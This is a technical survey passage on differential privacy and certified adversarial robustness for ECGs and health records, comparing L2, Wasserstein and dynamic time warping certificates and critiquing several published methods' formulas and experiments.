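*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* describes three places to add privacy noise: the input, the training process and the output. A system can have one guarantee for training and another for prediction, each with its own ε. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines both guarantees by training a model privately and then running a separate check like PixelDP's on each prediction.

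Training a model with differential privacy may even make it easier to attack. *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* cites experiments in which models trained this way were more vulnerable to adversarial examples than models trained without differential privacy. It also cites evidence that some training settings hide the gradients that many attacks rely on, which makes a model look robust even though attacks that don't need those gradients can still succeed. A hospital that wants both privacy and robustness therefore has to test for each.

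## Guarantees for clinical time series

The certificates for text hold when an attacker changes a limited number of words. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is a sequence of voltages, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. A guarantee for ECGs therefore needs a measure of the distance between two signals. The L2 norm has the simplest certificate, but it compares signals one time step at a time and so exaggerates small shifts in time. Researchers have also proposed certificates for two measures that allow for shifts, the Wasserstein distance and dynamic time warping.

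### A heartbeat one step late

A four-step signal with a single beat can be written as (0, 1, 0, 0). Delaying the beat by one step gives (0, 0, 1, 0), at an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41, from the original. Removing the beat gives a distance of only 1. By L2 distance, losing the beat is therefore a smaller change than delaying it, even though the delay is just 8 milliseconds at 125 readings per second.

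The Wasserstein distance treats a signal as material spread over time and measures the work needed to rearrange one signal into the other. Moving one unit by one step costs 1. In one dimension, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between running totals:

W(x, x′) = Σᵢ |(x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x′₁ + … + x′ᵢ)|

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
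| Running total, late beat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The distance is 1. A beat two steps late would be at a distance of 2, while the L2 distance would stay at 1.41.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses time before it compares the signals. It pairs the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other, uses every step at least once, and never goes backwards. The distance is the smallest value of √(Σ(xᵢ − x′ⱼ)²) that any such pairing gives. For the late beat, the best pairing is:

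| Step in the original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the altered signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Values | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Every pair matches, so the DTW distance is 0. The three measures rank changes to the beat differently:

| Change | New signal | L2 | Wasserstein | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step late | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
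| Half the height, twice the width | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Missing | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Two ECGs can have a dynamic time warping (DTW) distance of zero and still show different conditions, because doctors diagnose some disorders from timing alone, such as irregular gaps between beats. Most applications set a window that limits how far apart in time paired steps can be. If the window is too wide, a certificate could require the model to give the same answer for a normal rhythm and an abnormal one.

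### Negative voltages and unequal totals

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed the Wasserstein certificate in *Wasserstein Smoothing* for images, whose pixel values are never negative. They rescale each image so that its values sum to 1. ECG voltages can be positive or negative, and analysts often shift a signal so that its mean is zero. Its values then sum to zero, and no rescaling can make them sum to 1.

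In one dimension, the proof works even when signals have negative values, because it uses only the amounts that move between neighbouring steps. These amounts exist for any two signals with the same total. For example, moving one unit from the second step to the third turns (−1, 3, −2, 0) into (−1, 2, −1, 0).

Unequal totals are an obstacle because moving material cannot create or destroy it. The formula still gives a number, but it depends on where the change is. Raising the first of 96 values by 0.01 changes every running total and gives 0.96, while raising the last value by the same amount gives 0.01. Under the same limit on this number, an attacker could therefore alter the end of a recording far more than the beginning. Shifting the signal above zero and dividing by its total would avoid this, but it would discard the signal's overall size, which can matter for diagnosis.

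*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) applies the Wasserstein distance to ECGs without discussing either problem. If its attack changes a signal's total, Levine and Feizi's theorem does not cover the altered signal.

### Gaussian noise and the L2 norm

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for the L2 norm if the defender adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. No change with an L2 norm below

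r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the prediction. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certification and security, describes this approach as the best-performing way to certify with such noise. With two classes, σ = 0.4 and p_A = 0.90, the radius is 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51.

More noise increases σ but usually lowers p_A. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tried to raise p_A without adding noise. One known way is to train several networks and average their outputs, so that their individual errors partly cancel. The self-ensemble gets a similar effect from one network:

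1. During training, it adds noise to each signal and sets about 10 percent of the time steps to zero, choosing them at random.
2. Before testing, it draws five such masks and keeps them fixed for all signals.
3. It applies all five masks to each noisy copy and averages the five outputs to get one vote.
4. It counts the votes from 1,000 noisy copies and calculates the radius.

The masks must stay fixed because the proof requires the network to give the same answer whenever it receives the same noisy copy. Training took about a fifth as long as training five networks. The table shows the average certified radius and the accuracy in percent for a convolutional network at σ = 0.4:

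| Dataset | One network | Five networks | Self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine concentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) |
| Cricket gestures (X) | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) |
| CBF (simulated) | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) |
| Synthetic control | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) |

The radius more than doubled on the chlorine data, but both the radius and the accuracy fell on the synthetic control data. None of the six datasets is clinical.

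A poor classifier can also have a large average radius. On the chlorine data at σ = 1.6, a version that masks longer stretches had an average radius of 3.75 but an accuracy of only 54.5 percent. A network that gave nearly every signal the same label could produce similar figures.

Dong and colleagues also ran a gradient attack on the smoothed networks. On the chlorine data, with L2 changes of up to 0.25, the attack succeeded on 98 percent of signals against the undefended network, 55 percent against a single smoothed network and 24 percent against the self-ensemble. With changes of up to 1.0, it succeeded on 84 percent against the self-ensemble. On the cricket gestures, where the undefended network was harder to attack, the self-ensemble had no clear advantage over a single smoothed network.

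At σ = 0.4, masking lowered the accuracy of a network containing an LSTM on five of the six datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values, which are common in hospital records.

None of these average radii would cover the late heartbeat at a realistic scale. If a beat is a one-step peak three units high, moving it by one step changes the series by an L2 distance of 4.2.

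### Attacks on electrocardiograms

Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the Wasserstein distance small. It moves in gradient steps, like the search in adversarial training, and clips any single change above an L-infinity limit. If the Wasserstein distance is still too large, further gradient steps reduce it. Clipping first gives these steps a better starting point and generally made the attack more successful.

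They tested one plain network (MLP) and three convolutional ones (FCN, CNN and ResNet) on public ECG datasets. The table gives accuracy on clean signals and the highest success rate that the attack reached on each dataset, in percent:

| Dataset | Training signals | Classes | MLP | FCN | CNN | ResNet | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 100 | 2 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 62 |
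| ECG5000 | 500 | 5 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 100 |
| ECGFiveDays | 23 | 2 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 99.3 | 74 |

The paper shows success rates for individual networks mainly in graphs, but it reports that the attack reached 100 percent on the CNN for ECG5000. Wang and colleagues attribute the high rate on that dataset to its five overlapping classes, since the attacker could succeed with any wrong class.

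Only some of these tasks resemble diagnosis. In ECG200, the classifier has to distinguish normal heartbeats from heart attacks, but in ECGFiveDays, all the recordings come from one 67-year-old man, and the classifier has to identify which of two dates each recording was made on.

The attack success rates are probably too low. On ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, success eventually fell as the limits became looser. A looser limit permits every signal that a tighter one does, so the best possible attack would succeed at least as often. The search therefore missed some adversarial examples.

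Wang and colleagues also compared their Wasserstein attack with an ordinary L-infinity attack, whose limit they set to the largest single change in the Wasserstein examples. The L-infinity attack usually succeeded less often. But every Wasserstein example also satisfied that limit, so a perfect L-infinity search would have succeeded at least as often. The result favours their search method and does not show that a Wasserstein limit gives an attacker more freedom. They judged the altered signals more natural from plotted examples and did not report a test with cardiologists.

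### Adding noise to the flow between steps

Levine and Feizi's defence adds random noise to the amounts that move between neighbouring steps. Let δᵢ be the amount that moves from step i to step i + 1. The new signal is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ₋₁ − δᵢ

with nothing entering before the first step or leaving after the last. If the flows are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02, the signal (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (−0.10, 1.15, −0.07, 0.02). Its total is still 1, because whatever leaves one step arrives at another.

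In one dimension, only one set of flows turns a given signal into another with the same total. The sum of their absolute values is the Wasserstein distance. A limit on that distance is therefore an L1 limit on the flows, and the defender can use PixelDP's certificate for Laplace noise. With noise of standard deviation σ on each flow, the prediction is safe up to a distance ρ if the top class's average score s satisfies

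s ≥ e^(2√2·ρ/σ) · (1 − s)

This is PixelDP's e^(2ε) test with ε = √2·ρ/σ. At σ = ρ = 0.01, the top class needs an average score of at least 0.944, before any allowance for sampling error.

Wang and colleagues tested this certificate with σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies per signal. Certified accuracy was 100 percent for radii below 0.01, fell as the radius grew, and stopped falling above 0.1. None of the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on clean signals, which suggests that the test included only signals they had already classified correctly.

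The level stretch above 0.1 is also suspicious. At that radius, s must be within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1, which 100 samples cannot establish. But if every copy scores exactly 1, the right-hand side of the test is zero and the signal passes at any radius. The paper describes no correction for sampling error. With the usual correction at 95 percent confidence, 100 unanimous votes would support a radius of only about 0.012. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 samples, enough to support a radius of about 2.9σ, or 0.029 at this noise level.

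Wang and colleagues raised σ to 0.1 to measure how much accuracy the defence recovered. They tested only signals that had already fooled the classifier, so accuracy without the defence was zero. Smoothing corrected some predictions when the attack was small. The gain in accuracy shrank as the attack grew and levelled off at a low value above a distance of 0.06. When the attack could change single values by up to 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance. The exact gains appear only in a graph.

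Even the gains for small attacks may overstate the protection, since the attack was designed for the undefended classifier. A distance of 0.06 is also tiny, equivalent to moving 6 percent of a beat by one step if the beat is one unit high and one step wide. The defence therefore falls far short of covering a late heartbeat, the example that motivates using the Wasserstein distance.

### A certificate for dynamic time warping

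*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a certificate for DTW that applies to anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of a signal and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The attacker may want to suppress an alarm or cause a false one.

An anomaly score has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can distort its average over noisy copies of a signal. Liu and colleagues therefore use a percentile of the scores, normally the median. If an attacker changes the signal by at most r in L2 norm, the median score for the altered signal lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the scores for the clean signal, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the clean signal's 16th percentile is above the alarm threshold, no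 change of that size or smaller can suppress the alarm.

The next step converts the L2 radius into a DTW distance. The highest and lowest values of the clean signal within the window around each time step form an envelope. Under DTW, each point of an altered signal can be paired only with values inside this envelope, so the DTW distance between the two signals is at least the L2 distance from the altered signal to the envelope, which is known as the Keogh lower bound.

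Let Δᵢ be the distance from the signal to the farther edge of the envelope at step i. An attacker can change the signal by up to R = √(ΣΔᵢ²) in L2 without leaving the envelope. If r is at most R, the method certifies nothing. Otherwise, with M as the largest Δᵢ, Liu and colleagues give the certified distance as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

Suppose a signal has 100 steps and Δᵢ is 0.1 at each one. Then R = √(100 × 0.01) = 1 and M = 0.1. An L2 radius of 0.9 certifies nothing because it is smaller than R. A radius of 1.2 gives e = √(0.01 + 1.44 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.57.

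The formula is wrong, because the proof assumes that an attacker who leaves the envelope does so most cheaply at a single step. Spreading the excess over all the steps is cheaper. If every value changes by 0.12, the L2 distance is 1.2, but each value is only 0.02 outside the envelope, for a total of √(100 × 0.02²) = 0.2. In general, the Keogh bound supports only

e = r − R

The error can make a certificate invalid. Suppose a signal alternates between 0 and 0.1 for 100 steps, which gives it the R and M of the example, and an attacker changes every 0 to 0.125 and every 0.1 to −0.025. The L2 distance is 1.25, beyond the certified 1.2. But if DTW pairs each altered value with the next value of the original, most pairs differ by only 0.025, so the DTW distance is at most 0.31, well within the supposed limit of 0.57. A detector whose score falls steadily between the two signals could pass the L2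 test at 1.2 and still give the wrong answer on the altered signal.

The counterexample uses the standard definition of DTW. The paper's printed definition is presumably a slip, because it fixes the number of pairs at the length of the signal, which would rule out any shift.

Correcting the formula can shrink the radii considerably. For a signal with 50 steps, R = 1 and equal Δᵢ, a reported radius of 0.083 would become 0.015. The same inputs still receive certificates, because both versions require r to exceed R.

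### What the DTW experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server activity and credit card transactions. They do not describe any of the datasets as clinical. Average certified radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.351 at σ = 0.5.

Some of the reported maximum radii are larger than the stated settings allow. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9 percent confidence, the L2 radius around the median can be at most 2.46σ, or 1.23, and the DTW radius cannot exceed the L2 radius. But the paper reports maximum radii of up to 2.35. The experiments may have used more samples than stated or left out the correction for sampling error.

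The main comparison used an attack that could move each signal by a DTW distance of 1.0. F1 scores for one detector, COUTA, were:

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | L2 smoothing, attacked | DTW method, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
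| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The reported gain of up to 18.7 percent is the difference of 18.7 points between the last two columns for UCR-1. The certificate cannot explain this gain, because calculating a certificate doesn't change a prediction. The attack also exceeded every radius certified for COUTA on these four datasets, the largest of which was 0.53 at the default noise level. The gain more likely comes from using percentiles and from removing some of the noise before scoring.

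On clean data, the defence lowered F1 in 11 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and raised it in the other 13. For COUTA, F1 rose from 0.794 to 0.961 on one telemetry dataset and fell from 0.911 to 0.706 on another. On credit card data, COUTA's F1 fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.300, which is worse than random guessing, even though 99.86 percent of the inputs received a certificate meant to guarantee stable predictions.

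Point-adjusted F1 also inflates the scores of all the methods, because it counts a whole abnormal stretch as found if the detector flags any step in it.

Longer signals and wider windows make certification harder because both increase R. On the server data, 94 percent of inputs had a certificate when signals had 10 steps and the window was 2, compared with 33 percent when signals had 200 steps and the window was 10.

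### From one signal to a full health record

Wang's dissertation studies certificates for signals with one variable, but not for full health records. Records add several complications, the first of which is the number of variables. Liu and colleagues' method accepts many variables, but R grows with each one. For the 48-by-19 table of hourly measurements, a Δᵢ of 0.1 in every cell gives R = 0.1 × √912 = 3.02. With 1,000 samples, certifying any DTW distance at all would require σ above 1.2. Because the measurements run from 0 to 1, noise that strong would obscure most of the information in the table.

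Standard multivariate DTW shifts all variables in time together, so a late lactate result would not count as a small change if the heart rate readings kept their original times. The Wasserstein distance can treat each column separately, but it models changes as mass moving between hours, which fits laboratory results badly. Raising one creatinine value changes the column's total, which such movement cannot do.

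Irregular sampling makes it unclear what counts as a small change. These certificates assume a fixed grid of time steps, but a hospital may measure lactate twice in one hour and not again for a day. If software fills the gap by repeating the last value, DTW ignores how long that value lasts, within the limits of its window. Ignoring duration would tolerate small errors in recorded times but could also hide a delay that matters to the patient.

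Filling in missing values can make a small edit use up more of an L2 certificate's radius. Suppose a 48-hour column has two real readings and 46 cells filled with their average. Changing one reading by 0.10 changes each filled cell by 0.05, for a total L2 distance of 0.35. The certificate is still valid, but the edit counts against its radius as three and a half times its size.

A defender could instead add the noise to the real readings before filling the gaps. The filling step then becomes part of the base classifier, and the L2 certificate applies directly to changes in the readings. The certificate would not cover an attacker who adds or deletes a reading, because that changes which cells hold real readings.

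Health records also combine continuous measurements with discrete codes. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a joint certificate for inputs with discrete and continuous parts, such as words and images. They showed that separate certificates for each part do not combine into a joint one.

For example, suppose a model reads one diagnosis code and several rescaled laboratory values. The defender hides the code in 70 percent of the variants and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the values. If 90 percent of the variants are classified as high risk, the lowest that an attacker could bring this share is:

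| Change | Lowest share for high risk |
|---|---|
| Replace the code | 0.60 |
| Change the values by 1.0 in L2 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.37 |
| Replace the code and change the values by 0.4 | 0.52 |

Each of the first two changes is safe alone, but together they can reverse the prediction. In the worst case, every variant that showed the original code supported high risk, and none that shows the new code does. The remaining support is 0.60, all from the 70 percent of variants that hide the code, so 86 percent of those variants support high risk. Changing the values lowers that share to 53 percent, which reduces total support to 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.37.

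Delattre and colleagues' theorem finds this worst case for any discrete noise combined with independent Gaussian noise. It takes the ratio of each noisy variant's probability under the altered input to its probability under the original, and solves for a single cutoff on that ratio. The calculation must cover every permitted change to the discrete part, and there could be many for a patient with more than 160 codes.

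Their main experiment used memes whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together. Sampling each input separately, as *MMCert* does, certified none of these memes. They also tested the joint certificate on a table with mixed features, which is closer to a health record but lacks the long sequence of visits.
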